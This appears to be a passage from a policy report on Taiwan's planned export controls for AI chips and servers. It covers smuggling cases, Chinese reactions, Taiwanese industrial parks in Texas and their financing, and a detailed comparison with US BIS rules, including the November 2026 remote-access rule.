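Goods on Taiwan's general list need a permit wherever they go, so if the ministry added AI servers to it, a company would need a permit to ship them to a data centre in Texas as well as to one in Shanghai. The ministry handles ordinary applications in three working days, so the delay might be tolerable, but exporters would have to provide end-use statements for a huge volume of trade that nobody suspects. The ministry could avoid most of this paperwork by listing the products only for certain destinations, as it already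 does with its separate lists for Iran and Russia. But then smugglers would have more reason to declare a destination where no permit was needed, as the Keelung defendants allegedly did with Japan.

After the United States tightened its rules in November, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte held back some server orders for Southeast Asia while it waited for export licences, 商傳媒 reported. The region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business. Gigabyte said overall demand had not fallen, so the immediate effect was delay. A Taiwanese permit could add a second wait unless the two governments coordinated their decisions.

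Jason Chen, chairman of the computer maker Acer, was less worried. He said on 8 December that American oversight had never relaxed, and that companies already checking their customers would notice little difference, according to *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制* (2026) by 公視新聞, the news service of Taiwan's public broadcaster. He also urged members of Taiwan's computer industry association to know who their final users are. His reassurance is reasonable for large exporters, which need these checks to comply with American law anyway, but less so for small distributors, which may not have compliance staff. Acer is also not among the biggest contract makers of AI servers, so its chairman may be more relaxed than Foxconn's or Quanta's would be.

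The same report mentions an industry proposal to certify "non-red" supply chains, meaning ones free of Chinese involvement. This would give exporters an official standard for choosing customers. Certification might reduce the cost of checking each buyer, but it would not remove the need to track the goods. Flying Tiger, the company at the centre of the Keelung case, allegedly became an approved buyer and then sent its servers to China.

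The lawful sales at risk are probably modest. Customers in mainland China provided 7 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to media reports cited by Global Times. That figure is best read as an upper limit on TSMC's exposure, because it includes chips too weak to fall under the new controls, and more powerful chips already need an American licence. Companies that assemble servers may be exposed differently. Much of the trade that the controls are meant to stop is not openly recorded in company accounts.

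The wider economy can also readily absorb the cost. The government expects it to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate in 48 years. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed research body, forecasts that manufacturing output will rise by another 13 percent in 2027. Lin Chang-ching, an economist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, cautioned that forecasters may have to lower their estimates if companies cannot work through their orders. Export controls could contribute to that problem, but the controls that have delayed orders so far are American and would remain even if Taiwan dropped its own plan.

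### Taiwan's legislature and the US government

The criticism on record from the legislature has been that Taiwan's controls are too loose, and both the legislator who questioned Kung in June and the legal bureau in July wanted stricter rules. Neither the Kuomintang nor the Taiwan People's Party appears to have taken a prominent position on the October plan, so it's hard to predict how they would vote on a bill. They could object to the trade agreement and still support action against smuggling. The ministry could avoid a vote by issuing a notice instead, although the opposition could still question Kung about it in committee.

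American officials have also said little in public about the plan, but their role in the process suggests they have influence over it. Bloomberg reported in June that they were involved in reviewing the details, and the Taiwanese ministry has repeatedly confirmed that it is consulting them. According to Nieuws.nl, they believe billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware has reached China in recent years, so they have an obvious interest in the result. A criminal offence in Taiwan would let local police and prosecutors pursue exporters whom BIS can only penalise from abroad.

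### The charge of currying favour with Washington

China's government responded to the June report before Taiwan had confirmed it. On 17 June Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy on Taiwan, said that if the reports were true, Lai's party was "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence. Chen also accused the party of abusing the courts to disrupt supply chains and warned that Taiwan's own chip industry would suffer, according to a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN carried in Taiwan Sun's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*.

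Global Times made the accusation more bluntly. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told the newspaper that Taiwan's government was ignoring its companies and residents to "curry favor with the US". An unnamed expert called the chip industry a "certificate of loyalty" offered to Washington. The newspaper also compared the proposed controls with the January memorandum, which it described as an unequal deal.

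Kung's words partly support this charge, since Taiwan made the commitments he cited while trying to reduce a tariff. But Taiwan also has its own interest in stopping smuggling, because its server makers could lose business over it. Bloomberg's sources also said the government was still bargaining over how much of the American system to adopt, which suggests it wasn't simply obeying.

Li's economic argument is weaker. Li said that export bans could not hold back high technology in mainland China, but also that this ban would have "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry. Both could be true if China replaced Taiwanese chips with its own and Taiwan lost a large market. However, American rules have restricted Chinese access to the most powerful chips since 2022, so China already has a reason to replace them, and a Taiwanese rule with a similar threshold would add little to it. Li's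 warning would be more plausible if Taiwan also controlled the ordinary chips and components that make up most of its trade with China.

### The risk of Chinese retaliation

Retaliation is the more serious Chinese threat, and it may have a precedent. In July 2025, the month after Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, China's Ministry of Commerce put eight Taiwanese organisations on its export control list and banned sales of dual-use goods to them. Global Times mentions both decisions without saying that one caused the other. If the ban was a response, it was limited and left most trade unaffected.

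Wu Chia-hsun, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, told a seminar that Chinese rules introduced in April 2026 let China retaliate against countries that block its access to key products, according to 商傳媒. Wu warned that Taiwanese engineers stationed in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of legal action or bans on leaving the country when Chinese law conflicts with the rules their employers follow.

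Taiwanese companies already face that conflict because they must obey American export law. A Taiwanese law would change who appears responsible. At present, a company that refuses a Chinese order can blame Washington, and Taiwan's government can treat the matter as between the company and BIS. Once Taiwanese law also requires the refusal, Beijing could direct its response at Taipei or at the Taiwanese firms that obey.

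Trade gives both Taiwan and China reasons for restraint. More than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and components for information and communications products. Taiwan would be badly hurt if China stopped buying them, but Chinese factories would also lose parts they need. China is therefore more likely to take selective measures against particular companies or people than to impose a broad import ban.

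China's reaction may also depend on its relations with the United States. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it. If Taiwan published its notice during a new US–China dispute, China might treat the notice as an American measure and punish Taiwanese companies as easier targets.

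## The plan for Taiwanese industrial parks in the United States

When Kung confirmed the new export controls in the October interview, he also described a plan for Taiwanese industrial parks in the United States. The government wants more than one, starting with a complex in Texas. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan planning US industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026), the parks would help smaller suppliers of TSMC and of server makers such as Foxconn set up there. Kung said American firms and local workers could join them.

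The trade agreement provides for Taiwanese industrial parks in the United States, but Taiwan was planning them before the two sides signed it, and its government expects private companies to pay for them. The parks would make export controls simpler for Washington. A server shipped abroad from a factory in Texas is an American export, so US officials can stop it without Taiwan's help.

### Why smaller suppliers find it hard to move alone

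Ehsan (2026) points out in *Taiwan Is Planning $4 Billion Industrial Parks in Texas for Nvidia's Suppliers* that smaller companies make many of an AI server's parts, such as power supplies, circuit boards, connectors and chassis. The large assemblers are already moving to the United States without a park. Foxconn has a factory in Houston, and Quanta has won approval to spend US$973 million on server assembly. According to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, Wistron committed US$700 million to a plant in Fort Worth and had created more than 500 jobs in Texas by the time the plant opened.

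A connector maker with a few hundred employees faces the same obstacles as Foxconn, but for a much smaller factory:

- **Land.** The company needs a plot with enough power and water, and it has little to offer a state or city in return for help.
- **Visas.** It has to send engineers from Taiwan to install the machines and train local staff.
- **Finance.** Its bank has to judge a loan for a factory in a country where the company may never have operated.

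Production also costs more in the United States. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged this in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan 'epicenter' of advanced electronics manufacturing* and added that the supporting industries are less developed there than in Taiwan and will take time to mature. Each supplier would therefore find it easier to move if the others had already moved. A park is meant to bring many of them over together.

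The Taiwan Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (TEEMA) is organising the parks. Its head, Young Liu, also chairs Foxconn. CNA's *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區助中小企業海外發展 盼達3目標* (2026) lists three aims that Liu set out in July: roughly equal treatment for companies of all sizes, a single office in each park to deal with the local government, and facilities like those in Taiwan. The first two would give small firms some of the bargaining power that Foxconn has on its own. Liu also has an interest in the outcome, because Foxconn would benefit from having its suppliers nearby.

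An industrial park can't remove the risk that Taiwanese companies will pay tax twice on their American profits. According to 鉅亨網, Kung said in December 2025 that the US House of Representatives had passed a bill to prevent this and that the bill was waiting for the Senate.

### Who pays for the parks

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*, which summarises the Bloomberg interview, reported that Taiwan, meaning the industry association TEEMA and its investors, was raising at least US$4 billion. The Ministry of Economic Affairs said on the day the interview appeared that private businesses would fund the parks, that the government would assist, and that each park would cost US$2 billion to US$4 billion. US$4 billion is therefore the minimum for one park in the Tom's Hardware article but the maximum in the ministry's statement. The ministry's range is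 more reliable because it comes directly from the government, and Ehsan also gives US$4 billion as the upper limit for the first complex.

The published range does not separate the cost of land, roads and shared buildings from the cost of the tenants' factories. King Yuan Electronics, which tests chips for Nvidia, plans to spend up to US$1.4 billion on a single American facility, according to the Washington Examiner's *Major Taiwan-based chip supplier to Nvidia announces plans* (2026). Even a US$4 billion park would pay for fewer than three such plants. Either the estimate leaves out much of what tenants will spend, or the ministry is assuming far smaller factories.

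The government contributes loan guarantees for suppliers in the parks and help in dealing with American federal and local officials over visas and land. Kung described a similar division of work in December 2025, when he said the government would help pool resources and respect companies' choices.

#### The US$800 million guarantee scheme

In August 2026 the National Development Fund, a government investment fund, said it would commit US$800 million to guarantees for Taiwanese companies investing in the United States. The scheme aims to make funding easier to obtain and to share the lending risk with banks (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan fund launches US$800M guarantee plan for US investment*). It covers US investment generally, so companies could presumably also use it outside the industrial parks.

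A loan guarantee of this kind normally works in four steps:

1. A company asks a bank for a loan to build its American factory.
2. The fund promises to cover an agreed share of the bank's loss if the company fails to repay.
3. The bank lends its own money, on easier terms than it would otherwise offer, or makes a loan it would have refused.
4. If the company repays, the fund pays nothing. If it defaults, the fund pays the bank the agreed share and the bank bears the rest.

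Suppose a supplier borrows US$50 million and the fund guarantees 60 percent, the top of the range that Vice Premier Cheng gave in January. If the supplier failed and the bank recovered nothing, the fund would lose US$30 million and the bank US$20 million. The guarantee protects the bank, so the supplier still owes the whole loan and needs some capital of its own.

The US$800 million is much smaller than the fund of US$6.25 billion to US$10 billion that Cheng described in January. At Cheng's multiple of 15 to 20, it could still back US$12 billion to US$16 billion of guarantees, which at 50 to 60 percent coverage would support roughly US$20 billion to US$32 billion of loans. If the scheme uses similar terms, the first park is unlikely to exhaust it. TEEMA may have more trouble finding investors for the park itself and suppliers willing to take on the debt.

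### What the trade agreement requires

Article 6.1(7) of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires Taiwan to collaborate with the American authorities on setting up "one or more science and industrial parks" in the United States, and to make administrative and regulatory approvals easier for Taiwanese investors. The United States must coordinate with local authorities in seeking land, infrastructure support and tax advantages. It does not guarantee any of these, and much of the decision will lie with states, counties and cities.

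The paragraph doesn't specify a sum of money, location, size or deadline. Taiwan only has to collaborate, so it could meet its duty with one modest park, or arguably with serious joint planning that never led to a park. The paragraph also gives talent development and joint research as examples of what the parks should focus on, whereas Kung described a manufacturing supply chain. The phrase "including but not limited to" leaves room for manufacturing, but a park of parts factories with no training or research would not fit the text well.

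The plan's financing comes from the investment and credit pledges in the January memorandum. The memorandum's duty-free quota also gives chip companies a reason to build in the United States, though makers of cooling systems or connectors might not benefit from it directly.

Article 6.1(7) does not yet bind either side because the agreement is not in force. Taiwan also had its own reasons for the parks. In July 2024, during the Biden administration, the ministry had already selected the United States, Japan and the Czech Republic for overseas manufacturing parks (Taipei Times, 2024). J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, argued that suppliers should be where their big customers were. *TEEMA advances Mexico science park plan* (Tu, 2026) reports that TEEMA is also considering sites in Mexico, Poland and India, and that officials from the Mexican state of Sonora have offered help with visas and policy.

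The agreement therefore turned part of an existing Taiwanese policy into a commitment to Washington. In return, Taiwan gained an American obligation to help with land and taxes. The agreement may also have given Taiwan a reason to prioritize Texas over Poland.

### Investment announced since the deal

One park would cost between 0.8 and 1.6 percent of the US$250 billion that Taiwanese companies are to invest under the memorandum. Even at the higher cost, Taiwan would need more than 60 parks to reach that total through parks alone. Larger companies have announced nearly all of the investment so far.

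| Date | Who | Amount announced | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 20 firms at the SelectUSA investment summit | US$35 billion | A joint figure for many projects |
| July 2026 | TSMC | US$100 billion | For Arizona; raises its American total to US$265 billion |
| July 2026 | King Yuan Electronics | Up to US$1.4 billion | No location or construction period at the time; may overlap with other rows |
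| September 2026 | Companies other than TSMC | US$20 billion | Kung named none of them |

The May pledge, TSMC's July announcement and the September figure add up to US$155 billion, if they do not overlap. TSMC also pledged US$100 billion in March 2025 for chip plants, packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). If the memorandum counts that money too, Taiwanese companies have already announced about US$255 billion, enough to meet Taiwan's pledge without the industrial parks.

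The September figure is the least certain of these. Blanchard's *Taiwanese companies plan to invest another US$20bn in US amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the ministry had assessed which companies might want to invest more, so the US$20 billion is an estimate of their intentions. The ministry said most of it would come from chip companies, their suppliers and AI server businesses (Taipei Times, *Taiwan firms plan new US investment*, 2026). Lutnick presented the expected US$20 billion to US$30 billion as part of the trade agreement (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments*, 2026), whereas Kung attributed it to demand for AI. Each explanation suits the official who gave it, but both may be partly right, since companies with more orders have a reason to expand and tariffs encourage them to do so in the United States.

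Disclosed factory spending is much smaller. *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026) counts the factory purchases and investment plans that eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers have disclosed in Texas since January 2024. These make up nearly half of the eight companies' American total, so that total must be around US$6 billion. TSMC's spending belongs to a different category, but the park is ambitious compared with these commitments. At US$2 billion to US$4 billion, a single park would cost about as much as eight established manufacturers have committed to Texas in almost three years, and TEEMA wants to fill it with smaller companies.

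### Will the parks strengthen Taiwan's suppliers or hollow out its industry?

In September Kung cited a forecast from the industry group SEMI that global chip revenue would reach US$1 trillion in 2026 and US$2 trillion by 2030, and said that Taiwanese companies had to expand both at home and abroad to keep up with demand. Huang has said that Nvidia's supply chain can meet only about 70 percent of demand, according to Ehsan. As long as demand exceeds supply, a supplier can increase its output with a plant in Texas without taking work from its plant in Taiwan.

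Suppliers that stay in Taiwan also risk losing orders. Once Foxconn and Wistron assemble servers in Texas, they have a reason to buy heavy or bulky parts nearby, which saves shipping time and may avoid tariffs. If Taiwanese suppliers are not there, American or Mexican competitors could win those orders, and Taiwan would lose the work without its companies gaining business abroad.

The opposite worry is that the parks would reproduce one of Taiwan's main advantages in the United States. Chipmakers and server assemblers in Taiwan work close to hundreds of specialised suppliers, and Huang acknowledged that the lack of such a network is one obstacle to American production. If Taiwan helps build one in Texas, its largest companies will have one less reason to keep expanding at home.

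Lutnick's remarks add to this worry. Chen and Chi report in *Lutnick: Taiwan To Bring 40% of Semiconductor Production to US* that he said in September that Taiwan had agreed to move 40 percent of its chip production to America. Kung had rejected that target in January, so the claim is better evidence of what Washington wants than of what Taiwan has promised. TSMC's plans are more concrete. Taiwanese media reported in September that the company might build a second American site with six advanced chip plants, probably near Dallas. TSMC's management confirmed on 15 October that Texas was one option but announced no investment.

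Taiwan's government points to the industrial parks it is building at home. Work began in June on the country's first park for the semiconductor supply chain, in the southern county of Pingtung (Focus Taiwan, *Pingtung breaks ground on Taiwan's 1st semiconductor supply chain park*, 2026). Construction started in September on the Baipu Industrial Park in Kaohsiung, which President Lai said would strengthen Taiwan's chip industry (Focus Taiwan, *New Kaohsiung industrial park to bolster semiconductor sector*, 2026). TSMC plans to test suppliers' materials and equipment at a three-hectare site there, which it expects to make the testing 25 to 50 percent more efficient. This is useful evidence against hollowing out, because suppliers have a strong reason to stay close to where their main customer approves their products.

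Science minister Wu Cheng-wen said that TSMC's policy of keeping its research rooted in Taiwan would never change, according to 三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變*. No minister can guarantee that for a private company, and the promise doesn't cover factories, which are the main source of worry.

Present evidence favors the parks, at least while demand exceeds supply. A few billion dollars of parts factories would not empty Taiwan's industrial districts, and any large shift of production would come from TSMC's own plants. The risk is to small suppliers, because a company with only a few experienced engineers and managers may have to take them from its Taiwanese factory to start the American one. If orders later fell, it would have two half-used plants and a loan to repay, and customers in Texas might press it to keep the American plant open.

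### Progress since October

The choice of Texas was already taking shape in July, when *Texas emerges as frontrunner for Taiwan firms* (Tu, 2026) reported that Taiwan's electronics companies had decided to invest in the United States and were choosing a state. The article closely resembles a press release that yam News had carried four days earlier, in which the head of Jetton Solutions, a consultancy for Taiwanese investors, promoted Texas and its incentive funds, so it is weak evidence of what suppliers preferred. Kung's decision to start in Texas is better established. TSMC's American chip plants are in Arizona and the server assemblers are in Texas, so the first park would probably serve the assemblers more than TSMC, unless TSMC also builds in Texas.

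Liu said in June that plans for the Texas and Arizona parks could become clear as early as the end of the year, and that TEEMA intended to carry them out within a year (CNA, *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區招商3大產業 美國最快年底明朗*, 2026). In September, *Taiwan firms keen on investing in US manufacturing* (Chuang, 2026) gave the same deadline for the plans and reported that TEEMA would look for tenants afterwards. Little has visibly changed since Kung's interview.

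| Part of the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 6.1(7) | Signed, not in force |
| US$800 million guarantee scheme | Announced in August |
| Site in Texas | Bloomberg reported that the land was secured; the ministry promised details later |
| Site in Arizona | Under study |
| Private funding of US$2–4 billion per park | Planned, with no investors named |
| Tenants | None named; recruitment follows TEEMA's plans |

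The parks are meant to supply Nvidia, TSMC and Foxconn, but none of the three had made any commitment to the parks when Kung spoke. A purchase commitment from any of them would help more than another guarantee, because a small supplier could show it to its bank as evidence that its American factory would have a customer.

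## How closely Taiwan's rules match American ones

As of December 2026, Taiwan's export rules are closest to American ones on named companies, such as Huawei, and on the machines that make chips. They differ most on AI chips and servers. The United States has controlled the sale of these to China since 2022, while Taiwan only plans to add them to its controlled-goods list. Taiwan has announced no plan to cover some other things the United States restricts, including Chinese companies' use of rented AI chips in other countries.

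### The two rulebooks side by side

The table lists a Taiwanese control as planned if the government has announced it or journalists have reported that the ministry is preparing it. A promise in the trade agreement is not enough by itself, because the agreement is not in force.

| Subject | United States | Taiwan | Status in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Licence above set performance thresholds | Listing announced, threshold not | Planned |
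| Chipmaking machines for China | Licence for many kinds | Crime to export twelve kinds without a permit | In force |
| Destinations for AI chips | China with Hong Kong, Macau, other arms-embargoed or higher-risk countries | China; others undecided | Planned |
| Named organisations | Entity List | A list of its own, with Huawei and SMIC | In force |
| Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Licence for advanced chips, wherever the subsidiary is | Permit only if the subsidiary is named or weapons use is suspected | Absent as a general rule |
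| Foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | Alignment reported, method unknown | Planned |
| Re-export from a third country | Licence for the onward shipment too | No permit once goods have left Taiwan | Absent |
| Catch-all control | Weapons, military and some supercomputing uses | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and similar arms | In force, but narrower |
| Intangible technology | Controlled designs and software, however sent | No general control | Absent |
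| Remote use of chips in data centres | Licence for chips that will serve Chinese companies above a limit | No control | Absent |
| Maximum criminal penalty | 20 years in prison and US$1 million per violation | Five years in prison and NT$3 million | In force for some goods, planned for AI chips |

BIS rates chips by their total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation*

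If a chip can work with numbers of different lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) starts the main control at a TPP of 4,800. The control also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that pack enough performance into each square millimetre, so buyers can't get round the limit by using more small, dense chips. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

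Taiwan could adopt the same formula by notice, but the two governments could still disagree about which shipments to control. American rules depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a lawyers' note, explains that the withdrawal of a later rule had left doubt about whether the requirement still applied.

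Taiwan has to name such a subsidiary, or find signs of weapons use, before it can require a permit for unlisted goods. A Chinese company can register a new subsidiary much faster than the ministry can find and list it.

American law also applies to the goods after the first sale, whereas Taiwan's permit system checks them only once, when they leave Taiwan. The ministry can ask the exporter for a truthful end-use statement, but it has no authority over a warehouse abroad, such as one in Johor, Malaysia.

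The ministry has not published a proposal for the reforms on catch-all controls and intangible technology that Taiwan promised in the trade agreement. Taiwan's laws against stealing chip secrets don't fill the gap on intangible technology, because they don't stop an owner from emailing its own design to China.

The two systems also cap fines differently. Besides bringing criminal cases, the United States can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, whereas Taiwan's maximum fine is fixed.

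### The American rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later but stays open for comment until 19 January 2027. BIS uses "super intelligence" in the rule where it used to write "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.

The rule narrows an old gap. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that suppliers needed a licence to ship to it in Shanghai. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose former executive figures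 in Nvidia's board inquiry, provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

BIS now restricts such rentals by controlling the hardware. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide access to more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is the combined power of about 760 H200 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. BIS decides on each application case by case.

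Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS tried to prevent evasion. BIS adds together data centres that function as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers above the limit. BIS also dropped its usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content, so an American chip is still controlled after it is built into a Taiwanese server.

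Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they keep serving these customers without one, they face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to challenge, so operators may dispute them.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it judged that they do not pose the same security threat. A large Chinese shopping site can therefore keep renting chips abroad to suggest products, though the data centre's operator may find it hard to tell whether the same chips are also training a language model.

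#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues. The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips, so the licence requirement covers an Nvidia server that a Taiwanese company ships from Taoyuan to Kuala Lumpur.

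Chips going to American companies in the five countries, or to their subsidiaries, are exempt. The exporter must report these sales monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Taiwanese cloud company in Malaysia is not exempt, so it may have to wait for servers that an American competitor there can receive at once. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so an American operator that rented enough chips to a Chinese company would still need a licence.

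#### Chip factories and the repeal of the worldwide rule

Another change directly affects TSMC and Taiwan's chip packagers. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory that makes an advanced chip for a designer without approved status must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some ways of showing otherwise when the designer, or its parent, is in a country where AI chips need a licence. A start-up in Singapore that orders an advanced phone chip from TSMC may therefore have more trouble proving that the chip is not a controlled AI chip.

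BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The rule would have sorted every country into tiers that determined the licence requirements for advanced chips. It would also have added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). US controls now apply to selected countries, owners and uses rather than worldwide.

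#### Taiwan's equivalents

Taiwan has no equivalent of the American data-centre control or the presumption about chip designers. The new American control applies to a data centre in Taiwan that rents chips to a Chinese company, but the Foreign Trade Act's permit system does not, because nothing is exported. Once the ministry has added servers to its export control list, it could control some remote use of servers sent abroad without a new law. It could require exporters to declare which companies will use the servers remotely, and refuse a permit if the answer is unsatisfactory.

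For the five countries, Taiwan's plan could turn out stricter than the American rule. A listing for all destinations would also cover Japan, which is not among the five but was on one of the alleged Keelung routes. If the listing covered only China, a shipment honestly declared for Malaysia would need an American licence but no Taiwanese permit.

### A server sold to Malaysia and sent on to China

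Suppose a trader in Taiwan buys ten Nvidia B300 servers from a local assembler and sells them to a Malaysian-owned data-centre company that is on no government's list. Two months later, the company sends them to Shenzhen. The table shows what each government could do, assuming Taiwan both lists AI servers and restricts them specifically for mainland China.

| Step | United States, current law | Taiwan, current law | Taiwan, under its plan |
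|---|---|---|---|
| The trader buys the servers in Taiwan | Penalise the assembler if it knew they were bound illegally for China | Nothing under export law | Nothing under export law |
| The servers leave Taiwan for Malaysia | Require a licence, since 19 November | Require a permit only if there are signs of weapons use | Require a permit, if the listing covers all destinations |
| The buyer sends them to Shenzhen | Require another licence | No power over the shipment | No power over the shipment |
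| The authorities discover the diversion | Impose fines or trading bans, or bring criminal charges | Charge the trader with any related offence, such as forgery | Charge the trader with illegal export, if it knew about Shenzhen |

Before 19 November, the trader could ship to Malaysia without an American licence as long as it did not know about the Chinese customer. The United States could usually act only after somebody found out where the servers had gone. Now the trader has to apply to BIS first and identify the buyer, which at least creates a record. 商傳媒 reports that other big server makers, including Foxconn and Quanta, are working out how the new licences will affect their supply chains and delivery times.

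If the trader ships the servers without an American licence anyway, Taiwan's best chance to stop them is at the port, because it loses control of them once they sail. Customs officers could hold them for lack of a Taiwanese permit only if the ministry had listed servers for all destinations.

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips would need a Malaysian permit. Malaysia has therefore had formal controls on the onward shipment of these chips for more than a year, while Taiwan, which makes most of them, still does not require a permit for ordinary sales.

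As with the indirect Keelung shipments, Taiwanese prosecutors would have to prove that the trader knew where the servers were going. If the buyer deceived the trader, Taiwan would probably have nobody within reach to charge.

If the buyer instead keeps the servers in Malaysia and rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the rental would need an American licence if the data centre's chips serving such companies exceed 12 million TPP in total. Ten servers with eight chips each are probably too few to exceed that limit on their own, but the data centre would have to count any other chips serving such companies. Taiwan could not act against the rental under current law, and under its plan as announced it could do so only if the exporter had lied about the use when applying for a permit.

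### Nvidia sales to China that Washington allows

The United States still refuses to let China have the most powerful AI chips, but it may now license weaker ones. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, allows case-by-case review of some applications that BIS would previously have presumed to refuse. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B300 in the Keelung servers is too powerful.

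The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips for its own customers. The buyer must not put them to military use and must screen the people who use them remotely. BIS also requires that an independent laboratory in the United States test each shipment and that the application list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The November rule's summary lists no change to this policy.

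Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the easier review is available only for exports from the United States, which is the condition that matters most for Taiwan. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to qualify, a chip for a Chinese customer has to go to the United States for testing first. A company could still apply to BIS to ship the chip directly from Taiwan to China, but the new policy wouldn't apply.

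This makes a clash between the two governments less likely. Taiwan could ban all direct exports of H200s to China without blocking the sales that Washington has made easier, because those chips go from Taiwan to the United States first. But if Taiwan required a permit for every destination, the exporter would have to declare the end user truthfully. If the chips were already set aside for a Chinese buyer, officials in Taipei would have to decide whether to approve a delivery they knew would end up in China.

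Taiwanese officials would probably approve an H200 sale to China if BIS had already granted a licence. The trade agreement's export-control article doesn't require Taiwan to stop sales that the United States permits, and a refusal would harm Nvidia, one of the Taiwanese chip industry's most important customers. But the ministry hasn't announced how it would treat such applications, and Taiwan has its own security interest, because an H200 that helps the Chinese military is a bigger danger to Taiwan than to the United States.

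### When American rules change

If BIS loosened a control, Taiwan could probably keep a stricter one without breaching the agreement, but businesses would press the government to loosen it. If Washington began to license direct shipments from Taiwan, exporters there would ask why their own government was blocking sales that the Americans had approved.

Taiwan needs time to match a stricter American rule. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, while Taiwan's last additions to its own list took about three months. Even if Taiwan's government were very willing to match American rules, its own would lag behind for part of each year.

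It can also be hard to tell what American law is at a given moment. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for a year and a half after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS (2025) also suspended a rule extending its controls to companies owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other lists. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. The agreement tells Taiwan to follow controls "in force", which is hard to apply to a rule that exists but is not enforced. If Taiwan had copied the Diffusion Rule in early 2025, its exporters could have needed permits for sales that American companies were making without them.

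The ministry could avoid the delay by requiring a Taiwanese permit whenever American law requires a licence. The two systems would then always match, but a Taiwanese trader could go to prison because of a change an American agency made the same day. A government would struggle to defend this in court, and probably in the legislature too. A fixed Taiwanese threshold would be clearer but could soon go out of date. BIS's first threshold, from October 2022, depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data. Nvidia then made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and BIS dropped that test a year later.

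A more workable method would be for Taiwan to list advanced chips and servers at a stable, fairly low threshold and match changes in US policy through its decisions on individual permits. Officials can change how they treat applications without issuing a new notice, and exporters would still know in advance which goods needed a permit. The drawback is more paperwork for chips that neither government much wants to restrict.

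Washington's reasons for changing its rules may have little to do with Taiwan. The November rule came out as Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Trump often threatens Beijing with technology restrictions before such meetings. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Taiwan's Trade Administration may get little warning of some changes from BIS, the American agency whose rules it is trying to match.

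Congress could push American policy in the other direction. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. Taiwan could see the White House relax a control for the sake of a truce while Congress tries to restore it.

### What a Taiwanese copy would add

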